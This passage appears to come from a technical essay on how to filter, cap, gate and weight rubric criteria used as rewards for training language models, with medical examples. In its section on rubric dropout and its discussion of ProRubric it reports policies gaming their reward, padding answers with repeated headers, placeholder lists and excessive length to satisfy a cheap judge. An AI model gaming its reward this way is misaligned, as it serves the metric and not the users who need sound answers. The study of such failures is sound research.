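A criterion can also get few votes because it is right only for some readers. Suppose three of the five paediatricians refuse to endorse C2, which advises medical evaluation first, because they would send only infants with severe eczema or egg allergy for evaluation. The majority rule deletes C2, so the policy no longer learns to recommend evaluation, even for the infants all five would send. All five could endorse C2 if its author limited it to those infants. Missing context probably causes many such splits, since it was also associated with more disagreement over verdicts in Borgohain and Mariathas's data.

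Sometimes experts know all the facts and still prefer different answers, for example because they weigh a small risk against convenience differently. Dropping the criterion is easier to defend in this case, since it stops the reward from favouring one side. Replacing it with a criterion that rewards explaining the choice to the reader may preserve more of the experts' guidance.

Reviewers can also disagree because of how the question is asked. In *When Rubrics Fail*, twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 pairs of medical answers, with two reviewers per pair. One answer in each pair contained a planted error, and the reviewers judged whether it would change diagnosis or management. They agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Most disagreements concerned fabricated evidence, overconfidence, unsupported extra diagnoses and unnecessary referrals to emergency care. Without those four types, agreement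 rose to 84%. The paper argues that these errors do matter clinically, but that a question about management doesn't capture their effects well. A team that kept only the error types with high agreement would stop penalizing invented studies, even if every reviewer considered them unacceptable.

Vote counts alone can't separate these cases from real errors, but experts who didn't endorse a criterion can be asked briefly whether they think it is false, unnecessary or dependent on something the prompt leaves out. With the generous reviewers, only about 50 of the 1,000 criteria would get fewer than four endorsements, so this follow-up would take little time. Of those, 37 would be wrong, and the follow-up could save most of the 13 correct ones.

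### Filters in use

The two-thirds vote behind HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria is an agreement filter. The clinicians voted on whether a criterion was relevant to a conversation, so their vote is only indirect evidence that the criterion is true.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, report that 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations have at least one consensus criterion with positive points. If a developer kept only those criteria, the other 27% of conversations would have nothing to reward and would drop out of training.

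Their paper, which evaluates their own company's medical assistant, also shows how little the remaining criteria may cover. In one consensus example, a clinician asks about a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis whose oxygen level is falling. One criterion checks whether the response recommends emergency referral early and clearly, and the other checks whether it stays relevant without asking for unnecessary context. The assistant named a four-drug combination, but neither criterion checks whether it suits the patient. The criteria are more specific in a conversation from HealthBench's hard subset about a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed that won't stop. One gives 7 points for mentioning fluid resuscitation, and another gives 8 for the specific dose of clotting factor.

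Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google Research had experts agree on the criteria before any scoring began. For RubricsTree, their system for evaluating personal health assistants, a physician-led panel of experts reviewed 4,000 real user queries and settled on a tree of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. A language model selects the branches that apply to each query. RubricsTree divides each branch's weight equally among the branches below it, so a criterion's weight depends on the shape of the tree and not on anyone's view of its importance. If the panel removed one of two criteria at the end of a branch, the other's weight would double.

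As a training reward, RubricsTree improved Qwen models by up to 66.7%. This shows that a policy can learn a lot from a shared list that experts have vetted, but it doesn't show how much the vetting contributed. Measuring that would require training on the same list with the rejected criteria left in. An error in a shared criterion affects every query that activates it, but a panel can spend much more time on each of 100 criteria than on each of the tens of thousands in a benchmark with separate rubrics for each prompt.

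*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement among models to choose the criteria for training a policy that answers questions about images. Several leading models each draft a rubric for a question, and another model merges the drafts. Its prompt tells it to keep only the items that most of the drafts share and to remove duplicates. No program counts how many drafts contain each item, so the merging model may follow the majority rule loosely.

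Requiring a criterion to appear in a majority of drafts also counts each omission as a rejection, even though a model that left the criterion out might have endorsed it if asked. Suppose five models draft rubrics independently, and each has a 0.4 probability of including an unusual but correct criterion. The criterion will appear in at least three drafts only 32% of the time. It would be fairer to pool all the proposed criteria first and then have every model vote on each one.

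Policies trained with the complete method averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for policies rewarded only for correct final answers. But Yu and colleagues also changed how they scored and combined criteria, so these gains can't be attributed to the majority filter.

Their drafting prompt has another filter that may work better against reversed criteria. Where a trustworthy reference answer exists, the drafting model checks that it meets every essential criterion and treats any failure as a mistake in the rubric. A reference answer that recommends introducing peanut early would fail C4, so one trusted answer could expose an error that four of five experts endorsed. The check misses any wrong criterion that the reference meets, and a reference written in 2005 would probably have met C4. It can also remove a correct criterion if the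 reference leaves out what that criterion requires.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues filter rubrics using preference labels, which record which of two responses is better. A language model is given both responses and the label, and writes a rubric meant to explain the preference. The same model then compares the responses using the rubric. If there is only one pair, they keep the rubric only if the model picks the preferred response. If there are more than two responses, the model must get at least half of the pairs right, and they keep only the pairs it got right in the dataset.

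This filter keeps or removes whole rubrics. Suppose the label correctly ranks response A first and the model follows the points. The peanut rubric ranks B first, so the filter would discard its four right criteria along with C4. If C4 were worth 2 points instead of 5, A would win by 15/17 to 14/17, and the filter would keep the whole rubric, including C4. Preference labels can therefore expose wrong criteria that change the ranking of the labelled responses, but not those that other criteria outweigh. A wrong criterion that is outweighed at first may dominate later in training, when the others stop varying.

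The labels can also be wrong. For the medical and science prompts in *OpenRubrics*, they came from other reward models, so a rubric could pass the filter by matching those models' mistakes. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.7 on average when only prompted to write rubrics and judge with them, while a pair of models fine-tuned on the filtered data scored 70.1. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the rubric-writing method and the filter together, so the filter's own contribution is unclear.

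### What the filters lose

Criteria that many experts can agree on tend to be general, and general criteria are worse at catching specific errors. *When Rubrics Fail* measures this on medical benchmarks. The team generated answers with OpenAI's o3 model, had another model insert one clinical error into each, and scored both versions with the same rubric. They then calculated the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half, so a value of 0.5 is chance.

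Question-specific criteria scored 0.61, and generic criteria shared across questions scored 0.54. The generic group is probably mostly consensus criteria, since those are the ones that recur across conversations in HealthBench. Both scores are low, so most of the signal that a consensus filter would lose is weak. Still, the specific criteria were 0.11 above chance and the generic ones only 0.04. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, although the clinicians all agreed that such errors could change a patient's care.

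A second experiment gives more direct evidence about the effect of removing specific criteria. It used 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, with rubrics that a model had written from the relevant facts. Removing the criteria that checked specific facts lowered the score on the hardest pairs from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. With a single generic rubric, the results depended much more on which model was the judge, because the judge had to supply the medical knowledge. Dropping specific criteria should therefore do less harm when the judge is better.

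Generic criteria can recover some of the loss by naming a type of error. With a criterion added for each type of planted error, the judge caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors. But it also flagged many real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. Used as a training reward, the criterion for fabricated evidence could discourage a policy from citing recent research.

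Dropping criteria when judges disagree on the verdicts would remove a different kind of criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch had two model judges score three research assistants on 65 questions about AI, using 931 criteria from experienced researchers. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria that asked for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% for criteria about listing items or giving detail. These categories are rough because they were based on keywords. A developer who dropped the criteria with the most disagreement would remove analysis criteria at a higher rate and train the policy more on lists. These figures are not evidence that the analysis criteria were wrong more often.

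How much a filter reduces the policy's improvement also depends on which criteria it removes. Zhou and colleagues' policy kept 69% of its improvement on HealthBench after they deleted a random half of the criteria. An agreement filter deletes selectively, and if it mostly removes criteria about specific facts and analysis, the remaining criteria may not compensate for the loss.

### Dropping criteria at random

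Random dropping can also be temporary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of each rubric's criteria at each training step, keeping at least three, and draws a new selection at the next step. Evaluation uses the full rubric. All responses in a group share the same selection, or mask. Otherwise one response might earn points for a criterion that another also met but got no credit for, and comparing their rewards would be meaningless.

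The shared mask makes the average effect easy to work out. Let $m_i$ be 1 if criterion $i$ stays and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\delta_{ij}$ be the verdict on criterion $i$ for response $j$ minus the group's average verdict on that criterion. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage of response $j$ is proportional to $u_j(m)=\sum_i m_i w_i\delta_{ij}$. If each criterion stays independently with probability $1-f$, then

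$$\mathbb{E}[u_j(m)]=(1-f)\sum_i w_i\delta_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_j(m)]=f(1-f)\sum_i w_i^2\delta_{ij}^2$$

On average, dropout shrinks the contributions of right and wrong criteria by the same factor, so it doesn't correct errors. It also adds noise, mostly to advantages that depend on a single criterion with many points. If one response leads another by six points and $f$ is 0.5, the average lead after dropout is three points. When the whole lead comes from one criterion, the lead is six points in half of the steps and zero in the others, which gives a standard deviation of 3. When it comes from six one-point criteria, the standard deviation is about 1.2. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows general improvement, though they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

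Dividing by the standard deviation changes the average slightly. With the five peanut criteria and $f$ at about a half, training keeps three criteria at a time, so there are ten possible selections. Three contain both C4 and C5, three contain only C4, three contain only C5, and one contains neither. In the selections that contain C5 but not C4, the division gives C5 a full-size update. For the earlier group of eight responses, averaging over the ten selections moves the cosine with the correct advantages from −0.47 to −0.34, so the average update still points the wrong way. Once every response meets C5, C4 determines the update in six of the ten selections, and the other four produce no update. Deleting C4 permanently would stop the wrong updates, but a team can do that only if it has a reason to suspect C4.

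The experiments tested whether dropout stops a policy from exploiting its judge. The team trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science rubrics with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company scored the policy on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the largest policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. Responses from late in training contained many repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

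| Policy size (parameters) | Medical: none dropped | Medical: 30% | Medical: 50% | Science: none dropped | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so most of the benefit came from a smaller decline afterwards. For the largest policy, the cheap judge's reward on the full medical training rubrics was almost the same with half the criteria dropped (97.6%) as with none dropped (98.0%). Little signal is lost because a criterion dropped at one training step is soon used again. Dropping 60% of the criteria on medical prompts did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

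The gains were largest on criteria for substantive content, which agreement filters risk weakening. On science prompts, the largest policy's pass rate for criteria requiring a comparison rose from 41.9% to 55.9% when half the criteria were dropped, while its rate for criteria requiring an example rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%. But each condition had only one training run, and the stronger judge also scored against rubrics, so any wrong criteria in those rubrics counted as right. The results support dropout as a protection against the policy exploiting the judge, but they don't show that it protects against a reversed criterion like C4.

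Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because when one is dropped the other can still reward the same behaviour. If two such criteria are each dropped independently in half of the steps, both are absent in only a quarter of them. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so both are absent in half of the steps. It raised the stronger judge's scores further on both subjects and at every model size.

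A permanent filter should also treat criteria that make the same claim as a group. If another criterion in the peanut rubric gave points for not recommending peanut in the first year, it would repeat C4's error in different words. Experts might reject C4 but endorse the other criterion, and the policy would keep learning to advise delay. If the panel voted once on the underlying claim, the result would apply to both criteria.

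## Capping the points of a single criterion

Weighting and filtering both need experts' votes, but a team can cap points without collecting any. If the author gave criterion $i$ a value of $w_i$ points and the limit is $c$, the criterion counts for

$$\tilde w_i=\min(w_i,c)$$

The reward is the capped points a response earns divided by the total capped points. For negative criteria, the cap limits the size of the penalty, so −8 becomes −3 under a cap of 3. The clipping in the usual reward formula only keeps the total between 0 and 1, so a single criterion can still hold half the points.

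In the peanut rubric, a cap of 3 gives every criterion 3 points, for a total of 15. C4's share falls only from 25% to 20%. A and B each meet four criteria, so both score 12/15 = 0.80. The rule doesn't use votes, so the result is the same for the contested error and the shared error. B loses its undeserved lead, but the policy learns nothing from the pair, because C4's 0.20 in favour of B cancels C5's 0.20 in favour of A. A cap of 4 leaves B ahead by 0.06, and any cap below 3 also gives a tie. No cap can put A ahead, because capping never makes a criterion with more points count for less than one with fewer.

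Capping helps more when one wrong criterion opposes several right ones. Suppose the worse response earns 10 points from a wrong criterion, and the better response earns 3 points from each of three right criteria. The worse response leads by one point under the plain sum, but capping each criterion at 5 points puts the better response ahead by four.

### What the cap guarantees

If $m$ criteria are wrong, they hold at most $mc$ points between them, whichever ones they are. This limits the damage:

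$$\text{damage}\le\frac{mc}{\sum_i\min(w_i,c)}$$

But a lower cap also shrinks the denominator. The shares of $K$ criteria add up to 1, so the largest share is always at least $1/K$. That minimum is 20% for the five peanut criteria and about 6% for a rubric of 16, the median length in PRBench's finance section. Once all criteria have equal points, lowering the cap further doesn't change their shares.

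Capping helps most when a long rubric has one dominant criterion. If one criterion is worth 10 points and fifteen others are worth 2 each, the large one makes up 25% of the total. A cap of 4 points reduces its share to 12%, and a cap of 2 to 6%.

Dividing by the original total instead would make the bound fall in proportion to $c$. However, the change only multiplies every reward in the group by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation.

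Most of the points that a cap removes come from correct criteria. Independent reviewers endorse about 94% of expert criteria. If that rate also holds for criteria with many points, about the same share of the removed points comes from criteria that reviewers would endorse. If the 10-point criterion above correctly rewards advice to call an ambulance, a cap of 4 cuts the reward for that advice from 0.25 to 0.12.

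Capping can also create ties, because criteria with equal points allow fewer distinct totals. In the earlier group of eight responses, four advise waiting and four don't, and two of each four meet C5. A cap of 3 gives the same reward to the two responses that meet only C4 and the two that meet only C5. The cosine with the correct advantages rises from −0.47 to −0.24, but it is still negative, so the update still points the wrong way.

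### Why not use a median?

Robust statistics has a similar idea. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed an estimator that, unlike an ordinary average, limits how far any single measurement can shift the result. If four scales weigh a parcel at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 kg and a faulty fifth reads 20 kg, the average is 5.6 kg. The median is 2.0 kg, and a trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest readings is 2.03 kg. Huber's estimator keeps all five readings but counts each one's distance from the estimate only up to a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.3 kg, it gives 2.08 kg.

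These methods work because every scale measures the same weight, so a reading far from the others is probably wrong. Criteria measure different things, so a verdict that differs from the others can be correct. Response B meets C1 to C4 but really does fail C5. A trimmed mean of B's five verdicts would discard that failure and give B full marks. It would do the same for A and any other response that fails only one criterion, and the median would give full marks even to a response that fails two.

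A median is useful when several people or models assess the same thing. Yu and colleagues had several leading models score each response on each criterion, and used the median score to train their judge. This protects against judge error by limiting the effect of one model's unusual score. Similarly, if five experts each propose points for a criterion, the median prevents one extreme proposal from determining the value. Neither use helps if the criterion itself is wrong and everyone applies it correctly.

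### Equal points do not give equal influence

Even when a cap gives every criterion the same points, some criteria affect the reward more than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, explain why. Let $D_i$ be the judge's score on criterion $i$, and let $v_i^*$ be a perfect judge's verdict. The reward gain of the criterion is

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}[D_i\mid v_i^*=1]-\mathbb{E}[D_i\mid v_i^*=0]$$

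The judge's gain on criterion $i$, written $\Delta_i$, is how much higher it scores responses that meet the criterion than those that don't. Meeting the criterion therefore adds $w_i\Delta_i$ to the weighted sum on average, not $w_i$. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the judge's yes rate for responses that meet the criterion minus its yes rate for those that don't. A perfect judge has a gain of 1 on every criterion. For Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, the average gain on a labelled dataset was 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Some of that spread is probably chance, because the gains were computed within small groups of responses.

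Wrong criteria may have an advantage here if they are specific and easy to check. C4 is both, so suppose its gain is 1.0. C5, "Keep giving peanut regularly", is vaguer, so suppose its gain is 0.7. With both capped at 3 points, C4 adds 3.0 points on average and C5 adds 2.1. This breaks the tie in favour of B by 0.06.

Fan and colleagues found that equalizing the gains usually made rankings worse, even when they used the true labels to do it. With Mistral-7B's raw scores, it lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Dividing by a criterion's gain also magnifies the noise in the judge's scores when the gain is small.

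Their alternative caps each criterion's contribution after scoring. It applies when the judge gives a continuous score, here the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", which can be very large when the judge is confident. For each group, the method sorts the scores, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and takes the median of each as a limit. It then moves any score outside these limits to the nearer one. With $K$ equally weighted criteria and limits $c_-$ and $c_+$, one criterion can change the score gap between two responses by at most $(c_+-c_-)/K$. Capping only the points gives no such bound, because a three-point criterion with an extreme score could still outweigh all the others.

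Across two datasets and two judges, this clipping raised the number of correctly ranked groups from 961 to 1,007 out of 1,964. Limiting only the high scores raised it to 1,004. The benefit was larger in training, where a Mistral-7B policy averaged 52.2 on a writing benchmark with clipped scores and 45.8 with raw scores, over three runs each. But the ranking tests define the better response as the one that meets more criteria, so they treat a wrong criterion as right. The results support clipping as a protection against erratic scores, which doesn't apply to yes-or-no verdicts because they have no extreme scores to clip.

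Other training methods can increase a criterion's influence. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and standardizes each criterion separately within the response group before adding the results. If a fraction $p$ of responses meet a criterion, each of those responses gets a standardized score of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. In the paper's groups of twelve, that is 1.0 when six meet the criterion and 3.3 when only one does. A wrong criterion that a good policy rarely meets would therefore strongly reward a lone response that meets it, even if a cap had given all criteria equal points.

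### Limiting credit to what the response contains

A judge may also award points for something that isn't in the response. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested this by having a model delete from 1,000 responses the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the points in 82.0% of the cases where it had awarded them before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Including the content therefore added only about 18% and 30% of the points for those criteria, on average. Fan and Yoon also show that correcting a single such award can reverse the sign of a response's advantage.

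In one method, the judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. A second cap limits the whole reward to a rating of how well evidence supports the response overall.

The evidence score might also help detect a reversed criterion, because the judge can sometimes use its own medical knowledge. If it identified the advice to wait as outdated, it could score the evidence for C4 at 0. B would then get 12/20 = 0.60 and A would still get 0.75, so A would lead by 0.15. But this requires a judge with more knowledge than the rubric's author, and such a judge could also remove credit for correct but unfamiliar advice.

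Fan and Yoon also raise the weights of kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. A good policy keeps failing reversed criteria, so this adjustment could increase their weights. Fan and Yoon limit the adjustment so that, for example, an optional criterion can't outweigh a comparable essential one.

### Gates and vetoes

Some methods do the opposite of capping and let one criterion cancel the whole reward. Yu and colleagues label each criterion essential or additional and score it from 0 to 1. With $s_i$ for the score on criterion $i$, their gate is

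$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any essential } s_i<0.5\\ 0 & \text{if two or more essential } s_i \text{ are in } [0.5,1)\\ \sum_i w_i s_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If C1 and C4, the five-point criteria, are essential, response A gets 0 because it doesn't advise waiting, while B still gets 0.85. Failing the wrong criterion now reduces the whole reward to 0, no matter how many points that criterion is worth.

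In V-Rubrics, by contrast, a response that fails an essential criterion loses only that criterion's share of the reward. The rubric supplies half of the reward and the correctness of the final answer supplies the other half, so C4 would control 12.5%. The veto applies to pitfalls, which are mistakes that the rubric says to avoid. A confirmed pitfall cancels all credit for both the answer and the rubric. If the rubric's author had listed "recommends peanut before age three" as a pitfall, every response with the correct advice would lose all that credit.

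*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which divides a rubric into two to five groups of criteria. A response earns a group's combined points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The last two rows of the table show that the effect of C4 depends on how the criteria are grouped. The cosine again refers to the group of eight responses, and the grouping rows leave out the failure conditions.

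| Rule | Response A | Response B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.47 |
| Cap of 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Gate with C1 and C4 essential | 0 | 0.85 | −0.81 |
| C4 grouped with C5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| C4 grouped with C1, C2 and C3 | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.76 |

If C4 is grouped with the three warnings, a response that omits the outdated advice loses credit for all of them. Grouping C4 with C5 instead does less damage to this pair, but a response then has to give the outdated advice to earn credit for C5.

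Grouping can make a wrong criterion more harmful to a better policy. Suppose the policy meets criterion $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the others. If criterion $i$ belongs to a group $G$ with $W_G$ points in total, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_G}{\sum_k w_k}\prod_{j\in G,\,j\ne i}p_j$$

C4 and C5 are worth 8 points together. If the policy meets C5 in 90% of its responses, learning the outdated advice adds 7.2 points on average, compared with 5 under the plain sum. If it meets C5 in only 30% of its responses, the advice adds 2.4.

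Gated rubrics may often contain a wrong essential criterion. If each of five essential criteria independently had a 2.5% chance of being wrong, about the rate at which Kaul and Khurshid found contradictions with guidelines, 12% of rubrics would contain at least one wrong criterion. If the policy never gives the wrong advice that such a criterion requires, every response to the prompt scores zero and the policy learns nothing from it. If one response gives that advice, it may be the only one with a positive reward.

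Yu and colleagues' selection of training data could increase the share of prompts with a wrong essential criterion. They keep a prompt only if at least one of eight responses from the starting model gets no credit on an essential criterion. On one dataset, this left 9,551 of 38,870 prompts. The filter keeps prompts that are hard for the model, but also prompts where the model is right and the rubric is wrong. If 2% of the original prompts had a reversed essential criterion and the filter kept them all, they would make up 8% of the remaining data. Yu and colleagues reduce the risk by checking many criteria against known answers, which makes a gate much easier to justify for those criteria than for one expert's unchecked opinion.

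### Why a developer might still want a gate

The argument for gates is that a plain sum gives fixed points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet, so a policy can skip the one that matters and make up the points with easy ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a policy trained on a plain sum answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer did not lower the plain-sum reward, but it lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8 points out of 100.

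After training, the ProRubric policy scored 36.8 on the held-out physician criteria, compared with 26.0 for the plain sum. On the criteria specific to each conversation, the scores were 35.0 for ProRubric and 32.1 for the plain sum. With a larger policy, ProRubric scored 45.8 on the physician criteria and the plain sum scored 29.5. ProRubric still left the smaller policy well below its untrained score of 54.1, because it adds up the groups, so the policy can make up for failing one by meeting another. A model did the scoring, but it agreed with physicians on these criteria almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

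A cap could reduce the loss from skipping the important criterion. In the 16-criterion rubric, a policy that leaves out the 10-point criterion needs five 2-point criteria to make up the loss, but only two with a cap of 4. Changing the points may matter less in practice, though. When the team tripled the points of critical criteria and removed those for formatting and duplicates, the score on the physician criteria was 25.3, no better than before. Rewarding each criterion separately seems to be the main problem, and nobody has tested whether a cap makes it worse.

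The same experiments suggest partial credit within each group as a compromise. A version with a four-level scale scored 36.3, almost the same as all-or-nothing credit. If a response that fails one criterion in an 8-point group still gets two thirds of the points, a wrong criterion can change the score by 2.7 points instead of 8. All-or-nothing credit therefore risks more damage from wrong criteria, with little measured benefit. At the other extreme, putting the whole rubric in one group left about two thirds of response groups tied.

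ProRubric also has a model rewrite each group as a single paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict on it. ProRubric instructs the model to resolve contradictions between criteria, but an error that nothing else in the rubric contradicts could survive. The judge gives no separate verdict on C4, so a developer can't cap or discount that criterion alone.

### What flattening the points costs

The lowest possible cap gives every criterion equal points. Gunjal and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained a small policy on HealthBench prompts with model-written rubrics, then scored it on 1,000 held-out conversations.

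| Rubric used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| All criteria | 37.2% |
| Without importance labels | 38.8% |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

The run without the labels that supply the weights scored 1.6 points higher than the run with them. This is probably not a real benefit, since the table has no error bars, and repeated runs in Zhou and colleagues' experiments on HealthBench had standard deviations of up to 1.3 points. But it suggests that flattening the points does little harm on average. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score by 2.3 points, so the less important criteria may contribute more than precise weights do.

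The test is a limited guide to capping. When Gunjal and colleagues turned the labels into points, the values ranged only from 0.3 to 1.0, while PRBench's range from 1 to 10, so capping PRBench's points would reduce much larger differences. In Gunjal and colleagues' best-performing method, the judge sees the labels and gives one overall rating. If the ablation used that method, it measured the effect of not telling the judge which criteria matter most, which isn't quite the same as giving all criteria equal points.

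Fan and colleagues tested equal weights more directly, on a dataset that gives hard requirements three times the weight of soft ones. They computed the correct ranking with the dataset's weights, which should favour those weights over equal ones. With yes-or-no verdicts, equal weights lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly by only 1.3 percentage points for one judge and 1.7 for the other. With raw scores, equal weights did as well for one judge and slightly better for the other. These results are averages over many prompts, so they could hide a serious loss on the few where one criterion, such as calling an ambulance, matters far more than the rest.

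## Estimating error rates with confident learning

A cap treats all criteria alike, even if some kinds are wrong more often than others. If a team knew that two in five timing criteria were wrong, it could give them all less weight without knowing which ones were wrong. Confident learning is a statistical method for estimating such rates from imperfect labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed it in *Confident Learning* for training sets with some mislabelled examples, such as a photo of a leopard labelled as a jaguar.

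A team can apply confident learning to rubrics by treating each criterion as an example and a reviewer's decision to accept or reject it as the label. A model trained on other reviewed criteria then predicts the decision. If the prediction clearly disagrees with the reviewer's decision, the decision may be mistaken. One review per criterion can be enough because the evidence comes from reviews of similar criteria, whereas weighting by votes needs several experts per criterion.

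If the judge's verdicts were the labels, confident learning would estimate the judge's errors rather than errors in the criteria. Each item would be a pair of one response and one criterion, and a disagreement would suggest that the judge had misread the response. The judge reads responses correctly on C4, so the method would estimate almost no error for that criterion, even though C4 rewards harmful advice.

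### From predictions to estimated counts

The predictions must be out-of-sample, which means the model hasn't trained on the decision it predicts, because otherwise it could repeat what it had seen. Northcutt and colleagues split their image data into four parts, train a model on three, predict the labels in the fourth, and rotate until every item has a prediction. With rubrics, criteria that make the same claim should go into the same part. If another rubric's advice to delay peanut were in the training data, the model could learn that reviewers accept it and predict that they accept C4 too.

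The next step sets a threshold for each label. Let $g_i$ be the label that the reviewer gave criterion $i$, $\hat p_i(j)$ the model's predicted probability of label $j$ for that criterion, and $n_j$ the number of criteria with label $j$. The threshold is the average probability that the model gives the label among the criteria that have it:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,g_i=j}\hat p_i(j)$$

Suppose reviewers accepted 800 criteria and rejected 200. The model gives the accepted criteria an average acceptance probability of 0.85 and the rejected ones an average rejection probability of 0.40. A criterion with a rejection probability of 0.45 then counts as probably wrong because 0.45 is above the average for rejected criteria, even though its acceptance probability is 0.55. Rejections are less common, so the model rarely predicts one with much confidence.

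The method then counts the criteria that have label $j$ and reach the threshold for label $k$. If a criterion reaches both thresholds, it counts towards the more probable label. If it reaches neither, the method leaves it out. In the example, that happens when the rejection probability is between 0.15 and 0.40. With $C_{jk}$ for the counts, the last step scales each row up to the observed number of criteria with that label:

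$$\hat N_{jk}=n_j\,\frac{C_{jk}}{\sum_l C_{jl}}$$

| Reviewer's decision | Counted as right | Counted as wrong | Left out | Estimated right | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (800) | 540 | 60 | 200 | 720 | 80 |
| Rejected (200) | 30 | 120 | 50 | 40 | 160 |

The counts cover 600 of the 800 accepted criteria and 150 of the 200 rejected ones, so confident learning scales both rows up by a third to match the totals. An estimated 10% of accepted criteria are wrong, and an estimated 20% of rejected ones are right.

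The columns give estimates of the reviewers' two error rates. The reviewers rejected 40 of the 760 criteria that are probably right, so deleting everything they rejected would lose about 5% of the right criteria. They accepted 80 of the 240 that are probably wrong, or a third. The formula for turning votes into a validity probability takes both rates as inputs.

The scaling assumes that errors are as common among the omitted criteria as among those counted. The model is least sure about the omitted criteria, so this assumption could easily fail. The error rate would be 7.5% instead of 10% if none of the 200 omitted accepted criteria were wrong, and 15% if 60 of them were.

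### What the proof requires

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every wrong label and recover the true rates, up to rounding. To prove this, they assume that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the item's true class. For rubrics, this would mean that a reviewer is equally likely to accept any wrong criterion.

The simplest version also requires the model's predictions to be perfect, meaning that they match the overall rates at which reviewers accept right and wrong criteria. The generous reviewers from earlier accept 96% of right criteria and 75% of wrong ones, so a perfect model would give every right criterion a 4% chance of rejection and every wrong one a 25% chance.

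If nine criteria in ten are right, the thresholds are 0.94 for acceptance and 0.13 for rejection. Every wrong criterion has a predicted rejection probability of 0.25, which is above the rejection threshold, and every right one has a predicted acceptance probability of 0.96, which is above the acceptance threshold. The method would therefore find all the wrong criteria that these reviewers had accepted. Choosing the more probable label without thresholds would find none of them, because acceptance is more probable than rejection even for wrong criteria.

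A more general version of the proof allows errors in the predictions, as long as they don't move a probability across its threshold. For the generous reviewers, that margin is less than two percentage points for right criteria. This version also requires that reviewers accept right criteria more often than wrong ones, which is plausible overall.

The assumptions about the model are much harder to meet. A model that gives every wrong criterion a higher chance of rejection than every right one has already separated the two groups, and the thresholds only set the cutoff between them. A model trained on reviewers' decisions may instead learn what reviewers object to, and predict rejection for a criterion that is true but badly worded.

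The assumption about reviewers fails for C4 because reviewers who learned the old guideline will accept advice to delay peanut almost every time, while they may catch most other false claims about allergy. To see how this affects the two voting patterns for the peanut rubric, suppose the model has learned how often reviewers reject advice like C4 and C5, and uses the thresholds of 0.85 and 0.40.

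In the contested error, reviewers reject advice like C4 in 60% of cases, so the method counts C4 as wrong even if its own reviewer accepted it. They reject advice like C5 in only 20% of cases, which reaches neither threshold. In the shared error, these rates are reversed, so the method counts C5, the correct advice to keep giving peanut, as wrong and leaves C4 out. Reviews of similar criteria can correct a careless decision but not a mistake that most reviewers make.

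### From an error rate to a weight

Northcutt and colleagues use the estimates to remove suspicious examples before training. A rubric team can use the rates without removing anything. Let $e$ be the estimated share of accepted criteria of one kind that are wrong, so that each of them has a validity probability of $1-e$. If a wrong criterion does as much harm as a right one does good, the expected-value weight from earlier becomes

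$$\tilde w_i=w_i(1-2e)$$

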